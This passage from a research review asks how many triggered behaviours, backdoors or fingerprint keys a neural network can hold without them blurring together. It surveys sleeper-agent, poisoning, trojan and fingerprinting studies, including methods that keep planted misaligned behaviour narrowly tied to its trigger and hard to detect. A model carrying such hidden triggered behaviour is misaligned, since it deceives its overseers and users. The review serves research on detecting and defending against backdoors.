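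Adversarial training can supply near misses by accident. In *Sleeper Agents*, researchers looked for prompts that provoked the hidden behaviour without its real trigger, then trained the model to respond normally to them. They wanted to remove the backdoor, but the model learned to recognise its trigger more exactly. It stopped showing the behaviour on the prompts they had found but still showed it under the real trigger. This is a bad result for safety because the training hid the backdoor. It is also some of the best evidence for the training view of capacity, because the training reduced leakage without removing the policy.

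### Preserving the default behaviour

Zhao and colleagues reduced leakage without any near misses. In symbols, their narrowness score is

Δ(s) = B(s; s) − average of B(s′; s) over the other prompts s′

Here B(s′; s) is the behaviour's rate under prompt s′ in a model trained under prompt s. A behaviour that appears 60% of the time under its trigger and never elsewhere scores 60, and one that appears equally often everywhere scores 0. Plain fine-tuning tied the behaviour only weakly to its trigger. The mean score across the four backdoor triggers was 19.9, with a range from 8.2 for the digit string to 39.3 for a rare persona.

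They then added their penalty, a kind of regulariser, to the training error:

loss = error on the triggered examples + D_KL(original model ‖ current model)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. Zhao and colleagues calculated it only under the default prompt, so it penalized changes to the model's default persona but not changes under the trigger. Narrowness rose to between 56.6 and 65.4 for the four triggers. The average rate of misaligned answers with the trigger present changed little, from 61.4% to 62.7%. Leakage also fell under personas that the penalty didn't cover.

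The formula isn't essential. In a similar experiment, they taught a 4-billion-parameter model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Narrowness was 16.6 with plain fine-tuning, 56.5 with the penalty, and 58.7 when they instead mixed in contrast examples, in this case replies that the original model had written under its default prompt.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for where the difference arises inside the network by replacing some of a fine-tuned model's internal values with the original model's and checking how much of the behaviour disappeared. Replacing the values at the training prompt tended to have a larger effect when the behaviour had stayed close to that prompt. Behaviours that had spread depended more on the tokens that open the assistant's reply, which appear in every conversation. Training can apparently attach the same behaviour to either the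 training prompt or these opening tokens.

The choice of trigger also matters. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that some trigger phrases led to almost as much leakage as training with no trigger.

### Does better training remove blurring or only move it?

Zhao and colleagues tested their backdoors under a default prompt, a generic assistant prompt and three personas. They didn't try a different digit string, so the backdoors could respond to any number despite the low leakage figures.

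Clarke and colleagues tested a lookalike trigger in one experiment. The real trigger was a system prompt saying that the model's only goal was to pass a grading script, and the contrast examples all used the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." With no contrast examples, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the trigger. In the two mixtures with the strongest effect, the rate was 15.7% under the trigger and about 4% under the assistant prompt. The lookalike, which was worded like the trigger but lacked its meaning, did not appear in training. It produced misaligned answers 9.5% and 10.7% of the time in these mixtures, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. The models separated the trigger less clearly from the lookalike than from the assistant prompt, which the contrast examples had covered.

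More varied contrast examples reduce leakage. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on examples that mixed a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as French with capital letters. The trigger was a prompt that asked for the unwanted trait. In 5% of the examples the unwanted trait was missing. The researchers repeated these clean examples until the repeats made up a quarter of the training run, and placed them under many different prompts, including negations of the trigger. Leakage fell under every type of untriggered prompt they tested, including types not used in training.

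Leakage didn't fall to the level of a model trained only on clean examples, however. Placing the clean examples under a single ordinary prompt reduced leakage less on average, and for one trait, a poetic style, it left more leakage than putting the trigger on every example. Wrongly labelled examples did more damage when the unwanted trait appeared among the clean examples than when clean replies appeared under the trigger.

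They also trained models to show the unwanted trait only when the trigger prompt came with a particular password, using wrong passwords as near misses. They then tested nine wrong passwords and three altered versions of the right one. All twelve produced far less of the trait than the correct password did.

No remedy so far has fully removed the blurring. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), a face-recognition network had a particular bandana as its trigger. Adding correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas greatly reduced false activations by other accessories but didn't end them. With Zhao and colleagues' penalty, the rate at which a Llama model cheated on coding tests under other prompts fell from 87.1% to 24.5%, which is still far too high for a policy that should run only when its trigger is present.

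A network can also respond internally to a near miss while its output stays correct. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a clean model to reproduce the Harry Potter model's internal values on ordinary prompts, then measured the remaining gap between the two. The gap was 204 standard deviations above its usual level on triggers and 3.7 above it on near misses, although the model answered the near misses normally. Near misses may partly activate the trigger's detector, or the gap may come from the extra computation that rules them out. If they do partly activate the detector, adding more policies could cause the model to answer some of them incorrectly.

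Better training removes most of the leakage, and what remains tends to occur on inputs close to the trigger, where the examples gave the network the least guidance. Both findings are what we would expect if the training view is right. But all these experiments taught one conditional behaviour at a time, so although they show that bad training is enough to cause blurring, we still don't know whether good training would prevent it in a network that holds fifty policies.

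### Near misses per trigger or per pair

On the training view, the number of examples needed may grow faster than the number of triggers. Suppose each trigger needs 20 near misses. Fifty triggers then need 1,000, and a thousand triggers need 20,000. But if every pair of triggers needs its own 20, the totals are 24,500 and about 10 million. The number of near misses would then grow with the square of K, and training on them could become impractical for a developer long before the weights reached their capacity.

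There are reasons to hope for the lower figures. When a network learns several policies together, each policy's examples also serve as contrast for the others, because they show a different trigger with a different behaviour. The policies can also share one set of ordinary examples. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that using varied prompts reduced leakage under new types of prompt, which suggests that a network can learn a general rule about what counts as a trigger without learning each boundary separately.

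A small experiment by Clarke and colleagues comes closest to testing this view directly. They trained one model on five triggers, each a name paired with a language, using 3,000 number lists for each name and a shared pool of 30,000 contrast examples. When the names suggested their languages, such as Pierre for French and Juma for Swahili, the model used each language only for the matching name in all three runs, although its Swahili was repetitive. With common American names such as Kevin and Nancy, the model learned German and French but not Spanish, Russian or Swahili.

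One shared pool was therefore enough for five triggers that already suggested their languages. The second result counts against the idea that every trigger needs the same number of examples, since the same number worked for some triggers and failed for others. Spanish failed here, but in separate models with only one trigger, the name Michael had produced it up to 27% of the time, so an arbitrary name can trigger Spanish. Learning five arbitrary pairings at once may be harder than learning one, but the training mixtures also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

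The number of near misses required probably depends on how similar the triggers are to one another. If each trigger has about d others close enough to confuse with it, the network must learn to tell apart about Kd/2 pairs. A developer can keep d small by choosing very different phrases, and the total then grows in proportion to K. If the triggers are drawn at random from a limited set of phrases, d rises with K and the total grows with K². Prompts that contain two triggers raise the same problem, unless the network can learn one rule for all of them, such as following whichever trigger comes last. No experiment described here varied K while counting the near misses required, so growth in proportion to K is only a reasonable guess for distinct triggers.

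### What the view predicts

If training sets the limit, K should rise with the number and quality of the training examples and hardly at all with N when the examples stay the same. A network that confuses triggers when it holds fifty policies should improve when it is trained on more near misses, with no added parameters, and its error scores should approach those of a network that holds only one policy. If the scores level off well above that, something other than training is limiting the network.

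If the training view is right, errors should also follow the triggers. When a network confuses two policies whose triggers are similar phrases, a researcher could assign those phrases to two other policies and retrain from the same starting point. The confusion should then move to the policies that now have the similar phrases, and training on near misses between the phrases should end it. If the original two policies are still confused even with very different triggers, the more likely cause is that their behaviours rely on the same parts of the network.

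## Does the number of conditional functions grow with network size?

The stored-information and interference views predict that K grows with N, while the shared-machinery and training views predict that extra parameters alone will help much less.

The experiments that come closest to testing this used simple logic functions, natural languages and single backdoors in place of policies.

### Hidden parity functions

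*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides the cleanest laboratory case. It trained small networks on a task called multitask sparse parity. The parity of a string of bits is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. In sparse parity, only a few of the bits count, and the network has to learn which. The multitask version has many such subtasks, each with its own set of bits that count. Control bits at the front of the input select the subtask. Exactly one control bit is on at a time, and it acts as the trigger for its subtask.

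Here is a small version with four subtasks and eight task bits:

| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Their values | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0100 | 10110010 | 1st, 4th, 7th | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0010 | 10110010 | 3rd, 4th, 8th | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

The task bits are the same in both rows, and the answer differs only because a different control bit is on. The network receives the first two columns and, during training, the answer, but never which bits determine the answer.

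Parity suits this purpose because a network that has found only two of the three bits still has a 50% chance of giving the right answer, the same as guessing. Each subtask is a very small conditional policy rather than a fixed response, because the answer depends on the rest of the input.

Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks, 100 task bits and 3 bits per parity, so each input was 600 bits long. Their networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, or roughly 6,000 to 300,000 parameters. The most common subtask made up about a third of the examples, and the rarest about one in 17,000. Training ran for 200,000 steps of 20,000 examples each, so even the rarest subtask came up more than 200,000 times.

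Larger networks learned more subtasks. A network had to be above a rough size to learn each subtask, and that size was generally smaller for more common subtasks. There were exceptions, and Michaud and colleagues suspect that a network's random starting weights influence which subtasks it learns. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but only because it averaged over hundreds of sudden improvements at different sizes.

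An overloaded network in this experiment therefore seems to drop some functions entirely and keep the rest intact, much as Elhage and colleagues' toy network kept five features and dropped the others. However, the error scores can't reveal crosstalk, because two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A network that applied the wrong subtask's parity would score the same as one that guessed.

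### The estimate K = N/C

Michaud and colleagues propose that networks learn in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and a network either has it or doesn't. If every quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters can hold about

K ≈ N/C

At 1,000 parameters each, for example, a network with 100,000 parameters would hold 100 of them.

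They assumed a constant C and never measured it, but the estimate has a consequence they could test. Suppose the k-th most common subtask appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+γ), where γ says how steeply the frequencies fall. A network that has learned the K most common subtasks gets those right and guesses on the others. Its remaining error is then proportional to the share of examples that belong to the subtasks it missed:

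p_(K+1) + p_(K+2) + … ≈ constant / K^γ

Substituting N/C for K makes the remaining error proportional to 1/N^γ. In the main experiment γ was 0.4, so doubling the parameters should remove about 24% of the remaining error. On a log-log plot, this error should follow a straight line with slope −γ.

The main results were roughly in line with this. When Michaud and colleagues tried other values of γ, the line was too shallow for small values and too steep for large ones, which implies that K grew more slowly than N in the first case and faster in the second. They suggest that a network's size affects both how well training works and how much room there is. If so, the training view could explain part of the growth in K, since a wider network may be easier to train.

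The slope is also an unreliable way to count functions. The formula assumes an infinite list of subtasks, but this list stopped at 500, so a network that goes from 50 learned subtasks to 100 would remove about 40% of its remaining error, not the 24% the formula predicts. Counting the subtasks learned at each width would avoid this problem.

Michaud and colleagues did count how many subtasks a network learned from different amounts of training data. They used a network wide enough that size wasn't the constraint and trained it on sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. The number of subtasks it learned rose roughly as the number of examples to the power 1/(1+γ), as expected if every subtask needs the same number of examples. With γ at 0.4, ten times as many examples give about five times as many subtasks. So network size and the number of examples each limit how many subtasks a network can learn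 in this puzzle, and the experimental setup determines which limit it reaches first.

### What one parity costs

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, came closer to measuring C. They replaced the network with a formula they could solve:

output = a₁b₁g₁ + a₂b₂g₂ + … + a_K b_K g_K

Here g_k gives the parity for subtask k when control bit k is on, and zero otherwise. Training adjusts only the numbers a and b. Since no two subtasks are active together, each pair develops independently, and the equations have exact solutions.

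A real network has to build each g_k out of neurons. Nam and colleagues trained networks on a single parity and found that about four neurons per parity fitted the results. They used that figure to predict how well networks of various widths would learn five parities. A network with ten neurons, for instance, should learn the two most common parities completely, the third at half strength and the last two not at all. The prediction matched the average behaviour of real networks, but individual runs varied a lot because neurons sometimes went to a rarer parity before a more common one.

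About 800 training examples were enough to learn one parity alone, and the same number per parity fitted the networks that learned five. This supports the assumption that each new trigger needs as many examples as the last, at least for up to five unrelated functions.

If each parity also needed four neurons in the 500-subtask puzzle, the widest network there would have room for 125 parities. Each parity would use about 2,400 parameters, because every neuron has 600 input weights. This extrapolates a long way from five parities, but even a rough figure would challenge the stored-information view. Choosing 3 bits out of 100 allows 161,700 combinations, so specifying one parity takes about 17 bits and specifying all 500 takes about 8,700. At 2 bits per parameter, even the 10-neuron network could store around 12,000 bits, yet much larger networks still learned parities that smaller ones had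 missed.

The limit must have been either the number of neurons available for computation or the ability of training to find a solution, not storage. One could defend the storage view by arguing that a description only counts if the network can decode it, and that a layer of ten neurons has no general way to decode a list of positions. This is reasonable, but the number of bits per function then depends on the network, so the storage view predicts much less.

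The count can also depend on training time. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a network learned two parities, one of which appeared a tenth as often as the other. The rarer one took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times its frequency would suggest, and it began to improve quickly just as the network finished learning the common one. In a simplified model of this effect, the delay depended heavily on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. A network that seems full may therefore only need more training, and a different optimiser could give a different K after the same number of steps.

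### Does each new function cost the same?

In September 2026, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, allowed the cost to change as functions accumulate. If the k-th function takes a number of parameters proportional to k^δ, then

N ∝ K^(1+δ), and so K ∝ N^(1/(1+δ))

The estimate K = N/C assumes that δ is zero. If δ were 1, the number of parameters each function needs would grow in proportion to its place in the list, so a network would need four times as many parameters to hold twice as many functions. If δ were negative, later functions would need fewer parameters, for example because they reuse parts of earlier ones.

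Minniti and colleagues tested the constant-cost case with 504 subtasks arranged in eight family trees. A subtask at the top of a tree computed the parity of two bits. Every other subtask combined its own two-bit parity with its parent's answer using NAND, a logical operation that gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. The networks had five hidden layers and ten different widths, from 8 to 512 neurons. They repeated the experiment with three frequency settings. The last column below is calculated from their slopes as described above.

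| Slope if every function costs the same | Measured slope | Implied growth of K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.203 | N^1.01 |
| 0.250 | 0.259 | N^1.03 |
| 0.339 | 0.320 | N^0.94 |

On these figures, K is very nearly proportional to N, but the data are too imprecise to establish so close a match. The points scatter enough around each line that a slope fitted to ten of them is uncertain by about 12%, and each width had only one random seed. Some networks also forgot subtasks late in training and later recovered them. For the steepest setting, Minniti and colleagues chose checkpoints from before the forgetting started, and they say that a repeat of the experiment should set the rule for choosing checkpoints in advance.

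Related functions don't automatically share parts, even when sharing would save space. In a family tree of subtasks, a network could compute a parent's answer once and use it for all the descendants, but whether networks do this seems to depend on the training mixture. In a smaller version with only parents and children, the networks always learned the parent first when children were 1.1 times as common in training as their parents. When children were five times as common, the networks learned 73 of 96 children before their parents, apparently by finding a direct solution for each.

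Language models may not learn in such separate units. Michaud and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back). For some tokens, the prediction error dropped suddenly at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens depends on many quanta at once, but acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

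They also tried to find the quanta in the smallest model by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which weights mattered for predicting them. Group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the theory's 1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and the same method gave 1.1 for a parity network whose true exponent was 1.4. The result is therefore weak evidence that a language model's skills follow the same pattern as the parities.

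Multitask sparse parity also leaves out most of the conditions that cause blurring under the shared-machinery and training views. In the 500-subtask version, knowing one parity doesn't help with any other, so no two functions are similar. Each trigger has its own input line, so triggers can't be confused. One control bit is always on, so there is no default behaviour to damage or leak into. The experiments show that K grows with N for unrelated functions with perfectly clear triggers, but a developer can't assume the same for fifty overlapping personas with fifty similar passwords.

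### Adding languages to a language model

Languages are nearly the opposite case, because they have a great deal in common. They also provide the largest body of evidence from real language models. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) reported 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Part of the project concerned the "curse of multilinguality", the tendency of a fixed-size model to get worse at each language as it learns more of them. For this part, they trained models of many sizes on twelve mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text from each language in a mixture.

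They fitted the results with the formula

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / T^β

L is the prediction error (loss) in one language, K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of training tokens in the language being tested. L∞ is the error no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The middle term is the error caused by limited capacity, so φ measures how quickly the need for capacity grows with K. The last term is the error caused by limited data. If ψ is negative, each language needs less text of its own as languages are added, because text in the other languages helps.

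For all languages combined, φ was 0.11 and ψ was −0.04. Multiplying K by four multiplies the capacity term by 4^0.11, or about 1.16, and N^α has to rise by the same factor to cancel this. Longpre and colleagues' example implies an α of about 0.45, so the model has to be 1.16^(1/0.45), or about 1.4, times as large. Total training text has to rise by a factor of 2.74, but there are four times as many languages, so each one gets 32% less text than before.

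The table extends the calculation to other cases and compares it with the parity estimate.

| Increase in K | Parameters if K = N/C | Parameters in *ATLAS* | Total training tokens in *ATLAS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 times | 4 times | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 1.7 times | 5.3 times |

In the notation of Minniti and colleagues, δ is about −0.76 for languages, so each new language adds much less to the required model size than the one before. If this relationship held at every scale, the number of languages K would grow as roughly the fourth power of model size N, and doubling a model's size would make room for about 17 times as many languages. The experiment covered only 50 languages, so this estimate is not reliable far beyond that number.

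The formula also suggests that a developer may need few, if any, extra parameters to add languages. Suppose the original model uses the combination of size and data that reaches its level of error with the least computation. The data term is then about three times as large as the capacity term. If the developer keeps the model the same size, quadruples the number of languages and gives each language as much text as before, the capacity term rises by 16% and the data term falls by 5%, so the two changes nearly cancel. This is approximate because the exponents are rounded, and Longpre and colleagues recommend the larger model because it needs slightly less computation overall. Still, their results don't seem to show a network reaching the limit of its capacity.

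The storage view is consistent with this, since fifty languages that describe the same world take fewer bits to store than fifty unrelated data sets. Other results in *ATLAS* fit that explanation. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained half on one language and half on another with models trained on one language alone, and scored how much the second language helped (above zero) or hindered (below zero). They measured some pairs directly and estimated the rest. Pairs that shared a script averaged −0.23 and pairs that didn't averaged −0.39, so similar languages interfered with each other less. Badly matched pairs also interfered less in larger models.

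This may still be consistent with the shared-machinery view, even though that view predicts the most trouble between similar policies and little relief from extra size. *ATLAS* measured how well models predict text in each language, not whether they mix languages up. Shared parts could make Spanish and Portuguese easier to learn together and also easier to confuse, and the loss would mostly reflect the easier learning.

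Confusion is also unlikely here, because a few words of French are enough to show that the next word should be French. No model in these experiments had to learn that an arbitrary phrase means "switch to French", so the figures don't include the capacity needed to recognise triggers. Languages also rarely conflict, since learning German doesn't change how a French sentence should continue. Two personas, however, have to answer the same question differently, so a set of conflicting policies might have a much larger φ than a set of languages.

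The formula doesn't give a maximum K either, because the error rises gradually as languages are added, with no point at which the model fails.

### The smallest network that holds one backdoor

A network can also be too small to learn even one trigger. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, studied models that learn to match images with captions. Their backdoor was meant to make the network assign any image with a small checkerboard patch to one chosen category. They trained eight models of each size and measured, in standard deviations, how much more similar the network's representations were for two images with the patch than for two ordinary images.

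With 1 million parameters, the backdoor never worked. With 5 million, some models learned the backdoor and scored 5.4, while others hardly responded to the patch and scored 0.3. With 30 million, every model scored between 5.1 and 5.9.

This is the clearest case of size making a difference to a planted trigger, but storage can't be the reason, because the smallest model could hold 2 million bits at 2 bits per parameter and a fixed response to a patch needs very few. Capacity is what a network can hold under the best training. Some training runs at 5 million parameters produced the backdoor, so a model of that size has room for at least one, even though other runs failed. The same could be true at 1 million parameters, since eight failures don't prove that success is impossible.

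The parity experiments suggest an explanation, because small networks in them learned the common subtasks and missed the rare ones. Images with the patch were a tiny share of the training data, so a small model may have used all its capacity on ordinary images, which would have reduced its error far more than learning the patch. If so, the minimum network size for one backdoor should fall when the trigger appears more often in training. Carlini and Terzis didn't test network size and trigger frequency together.

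Large language models learn a single fixed response to a trigger so easily that their size doesn't matter. Souly and colleagues needed no more poisoned documents to train their largest models to output gibberish on a trigger than to train their smallest.

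## How many triggers have been placed in one model, and did they stay separate?

Researchers have put as many as 24,576 triggers into one language model without much harm to its other abilities. Each of those triggers produces only a single token, though, and the counts for more complex behaviours are far lower. Most researchers didn't keep adding triggers until the network failed, so their counts are lower bounds on how many it can hold.

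### One token per trigger

The largest count comes from model fingerprinting, which lets developers recognise their own models. Before releasing a model, its owner trains it to give a particular response to each of several secret prompts, called keys. If another company later offers a suspiciously similar model, the owner can send the keys to that model and check whether it gives the trained responses. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) mostly used ten keys per model, all with the same response, and went no higher to keep the method lightweight.

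Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, wanted far more keys, because a dishonest company can block any key that the owner has already used in public. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on keys of 16 tokens with responses of one token. To measure damage to the default behaviour, they used the model's average score on six standard tests. The result depended on the kind of key and response:

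| Key | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | Random token | Test scores fell markedly after 256 pairs |
| Random tokens | Random token | Many pairs did little harm, but a company could easily filter out such keys |
| Ordinary English | Plausible but uncommon token | No significant fall with 24,576 pairs |

To find a plausible but uncommon response, they ranked the original model's possible next tokens from most to least likely. They skipped the top tokens that together made up 80% of the probability, then picked one of the next three at random. Suppose the probabilities are 50%, 20%, 12%, 5%, 3%, 2% and so on. The first three tokens cover 82%, so the response is one of the tokens at 5%, 3% or 2%. In practice, the original model gave the chosen tokens an average probability of 1.4%.

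In one example, the key was a sentence about proteins that broke off after "they play a vital role", and the response continued it with "as enzymes in the body". With the random method, the response to a similar sentence was a remark about Le Corbusier's architecture.

The training method also affected how much the pairs lowered the model's test scores. After plain fine-tuning on 1,024 pairs, the model's average score was 43.5 with random responses and 58.0 with plausible ones. When Nasery and colleagues also kept the weights close to the original model's and mixed in text that the original model had written, the scores rose to 55.8 and 61.1. These safeguards prevented much of the damage from random responses, but plausible responses did less damage even without them.

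Increasing K, the number of key-response pairs, eventually harmed the model's default behaviour when the responses to English keys were random. Plausible responses caused no such harm with up to 24,576 pairs, so the model can hold at least that many pairs of this kind.

### Was storage the limit?

Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one response takes at most about 17 bits, and specifying all 24,576 takes about 420,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model can store 16 billion bits, so the responses would use 0.003% of its capacity. The network must also recognise the keys, but even if it stored every key word for word, the total would be about 7 million bits, or 0.04% of capacity.

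Storage explains the damage from random responses even less well, because 256 of them take up only about 4,400 bits. Pairs of random keys and random responses contain more information than pairs with English keys, yet they did less harm.

Plausible responses take fewer bits to store than random tokens because the model already gives them a higher probability, but the saving is too small for the storage view to explain why the number of pairs the model could hold without marked damage rose at least 96-fold. An outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to specify, which averages about 7.4 bits for the plausible responses, going by Nasery and colleagues' figures. A random token averages at least 17 bits, and probably a good deal more, since most tokens make no sense after a given sentence. A calculation more favorable to the storage view assumes that the network learns the selection rule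 and stores only which of the three candidates came up. That takes 1.6 bits, about a tenth of the 17 bits for a random token.

Nasery and colleagues suggest that random responses do harm because the model has to change so much to produce them. An English key goes through the same parts of the network as any other English sentence, so training the model to output an absurd word after a sentence about proteins probably disturbs its predictions for similar sentences. A string of random words resembles nothing a user would type, so the model can learn an odd response to it without changing much else. This fits the shared-machinery view, although that view is mainly about conflicts between policies, and the conflict here is between a trigger and the default behaviour.

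Plausible responses could be much longer than one token and still do little damage, probably because the model chose every token after the first as it normally would. Nasery and colleagues also added neurons to the network and trained only the new weights on the pairs. With 1,024 pairs, adding 0.1% more parameters was enough to improve the test scores. The gain probably came from leaving the original weights unchanged rather than from extra storage, since the original network already had plenty.

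### What happened with more pairs and smaller models

Before any further training, the model gave the correct response to 99.2% of keys when it held 1,024 pairs and to 99.3% when it held 4,096. The model has only one most likely next token for each key, so at most about 1% of keys could have produced another key's response. Few other experiments set such a low upper bound on crosstalk, though this one tested only fixed responses.

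When a system prompt or other instruction came before the key, recall fell to 55.1% with 1,024 pairs and 54.2% with 4,096. After Nasery and colleagues included a variety of system prompts in the training, recall rose to 98.5% and 98.6%. As the training view predicts, changing the training examples affected recall far more than quadrupling the number of pairs.

The number of pairs mattered more after the model was trained on other data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers, the model still recalled 77% of the pairs when it had been taught 1,024, but only a little over 60% when it had been taught 8,192. It still recalled more pairs in total from the larger set, more than 4,900 compared with about 790.

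Nasery and colleagues attribute the falling percentage to a drop in the average probability the model gave to the correct responses. This drop occurred as they added pairs, before the extra fine-tuning. It left more of the responses only slightly more probable than the alternatives, so a small change in the weights was enough to lose them.

The interference view predicts this kind of gradual weakening, but the safeguards could also explain it. They limit how far the model can move from the original, so each pair may get a smaller share of the permitted change as the number of pairs grows. Repeating the experiment with weaker safeguards at each K would help separate the two explanations.

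The model also forgot fewer pairs when the later training used mathematics problems than when it used an equal number of Alpaca examples. Nasery and colleagues think this is because mathematics problems look less like the keys.

They repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Test scores again fell very little, and even the smallest model recalled nearly half of 8,192 pairs after the Alpaca training. With 1,024 pairs, these two models recalled more than the larger model in the first experiment.

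These results don't contradict the views that K grows with N, because no model reached its limit. The responses for 8,192 pairs take up about 139,000 bits, or 0.007% of what a 1-billion-parameter model can store. To find out whether the limit grows with size, researchers would have to keep adding pairs until each model failed.

### A thousand planted strings

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used models with many backdoors, which the organisers called trojans. Accounts differ on how many each model held. The conference page, NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, advertised "thousands of trojans" in a model. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, by a winning team (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), mentions "hundreds" in passing but also gives the exact figure of 1,000 triggers. *Trojan Detection in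 Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) also gives 1,000 per model, with ten triggers for each of 100 harmful strings.

The competition used models of two sizes, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Both held the same number of backdoors, so the competition can't show how capacity changes with size. It was meant to test whether outsiders could find the triggers. Competitors received all 100 harmful strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 80 triggers.

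The best teams found inputs that made the models produce nearly all the strings, but these inputs were not the planted triggers. On a scale from 0 to 1, no team's inputs scored above 0.17 for similarity to the real triggers, while randomly chosen sentences scored 0.14 to 0.17. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports much the same result for the smaller model. It suggests that the real triggers should be even harder to recover from larger models, which have more ways to encode them, but the experiments didn't include one.

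Unintended triggers are leakage only in a loose sense. Competitors found them with automated searches designed to force a particular output. Similar searches can force chosen text from models with no planted backdoors, so their success doesn't mean that the 1,000 triggers had spread into ordinary language.

Straznickas and colleagues also tested how precisely the network had learned each trigger by checking whether small changes to its wording made the harmful string more likely. In the smaller model from the final round, no small change did so for about 33% of the triggers tested, compared with only 5.5% in the practice-round model of the same size. The organisers had since used a form of adversarial training to make triggers harder to find, which probably explains the improvement.

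One observation suggests that the backdoors weren't fully independent. A search for an input that would produce one string was much faster when it started from the known trigger for an unrelated string, sometimes taking only one to three steps. The starting trigger still produced its own string, so this isn't crosstalk, but it suggests that the network represents many planted triggers in a similar way even when their wording has nothing in common. A small change to an input might therefore switch it from one backdoor to another.

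### Several triggers for the same behaviour

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models that held three triggers with models that held one. They used three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters each. The triggers were names, such as "James Bond", and each made the model misclassify a text, for example by labelling a positive film review as negative.

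Each trigger worked about as well alongside the others as alone, with success rates differing by less than 2 percentage points. For instance, "James Bond" succeeded 89.5% of the time on its own in a Llama model and 88.2% with two other triggers present. Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the triggers occupy separate regions inside the network, but the experiment can't establish this. All three triggers had the same effect, so the scores would have been the same even if the network had responded to one as if it were another.

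Their next experiment suggests that similar triggers merge. A Llama model trained with "James Bond" as its only trigger misclassified 42.7% of texts that contained just "James", compared with a background rate of about 20%. They then trained new versions with two further triggers, chosen for how closely the model's internal representations of them resembled that of "James Bond".

| Other triggers in the same model | Errors on "James Bond" | Errors on "James" alone |
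|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 42.7% |
| Two very similar | 88.2% | 70.9% |
| Two moderately similar | 88.5% | 52.1% |
| Two less similar | 88.2% | 43.0% |

The last three versions held the same number of triggers, so the increase must come from the similarity of the triggers, not from K. With very similar triggers, the network seems to have learned to respond to a family of names. This doesn't matter to an attacker who wants the same output from all of them. It would be a problem for a developer who wanted each name to select a different policy, although training would then also push the network to distinguish the names. The models with eight backdoors that Bouger and colleagues trained are a better test of separation because their triggers produce different outputs.

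### Image generators

Two studies of image generators increased the number of backdoors in steps. *Combinational Backdoor Attack Against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) put backdoors in Stable Diffusion, which produces pictures from written descriptions. Some triggers produced a preset picture whatever the description said, which is a fixed response. Others changed the style, for example to Van Gogh's, while the picture still followed the description, which makes them simple behaviours. The researchers added up to ten backdoors of one type, and in another test mixed the two types in one model. The success of the backdoors and the quality of ordinary pictures both declined only slightly, and the researchers stopped at ten without reaching a failure.

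Their scores are averages over all the backdoors in a model. If two of the ten always produced each other's output and the rest worked perfectly, the average success rate would still be 80%.

*PersGuard* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses backdoors to protect people's privacy. Users can fine-tune an image generator on a few photographs so that it produces new pictures of a particular person or object. Before releasing the generator, the company plants a backdoor for each protected subject. If someone then fine-tunes the generator on photographs of that subject, it produces something else, such as a rabbit instead of a particular dog.

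Liu and colleagues first tested a dog, a backpack and a toy, and measured how closely the output resembled the intended replacement, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores fell from 0.94, 0.82 and 0.97 with one backdoor per model to 0.91, 0.78 and 0.92 with all three in one model. They suggest that the backdoors compete for the same weights.

They then added more backdoors. Protection stayed stable when the protected subjects came from different categories, but declined mildly when they all came from the same category, such as human faces. This is close to the experiment needed to test the shared-machinery view, and the direction of the result supports that view. However, the effect was small, and the backdoors never failed.

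It also measured how well the protection worked, but not whether the model confused one subject with another. In a separate test with five faces, the model replaced all of them with Superman, so confusing two people would not have changed the output.

The table compares the studies that give a definite count:

| What a trigger produces | Study | Triggers in one model | What happened as K rose |
|---|---|---|---|
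| A random token after an English key | Nasery and colleagues | 256 before marked damage | Test scores fell |
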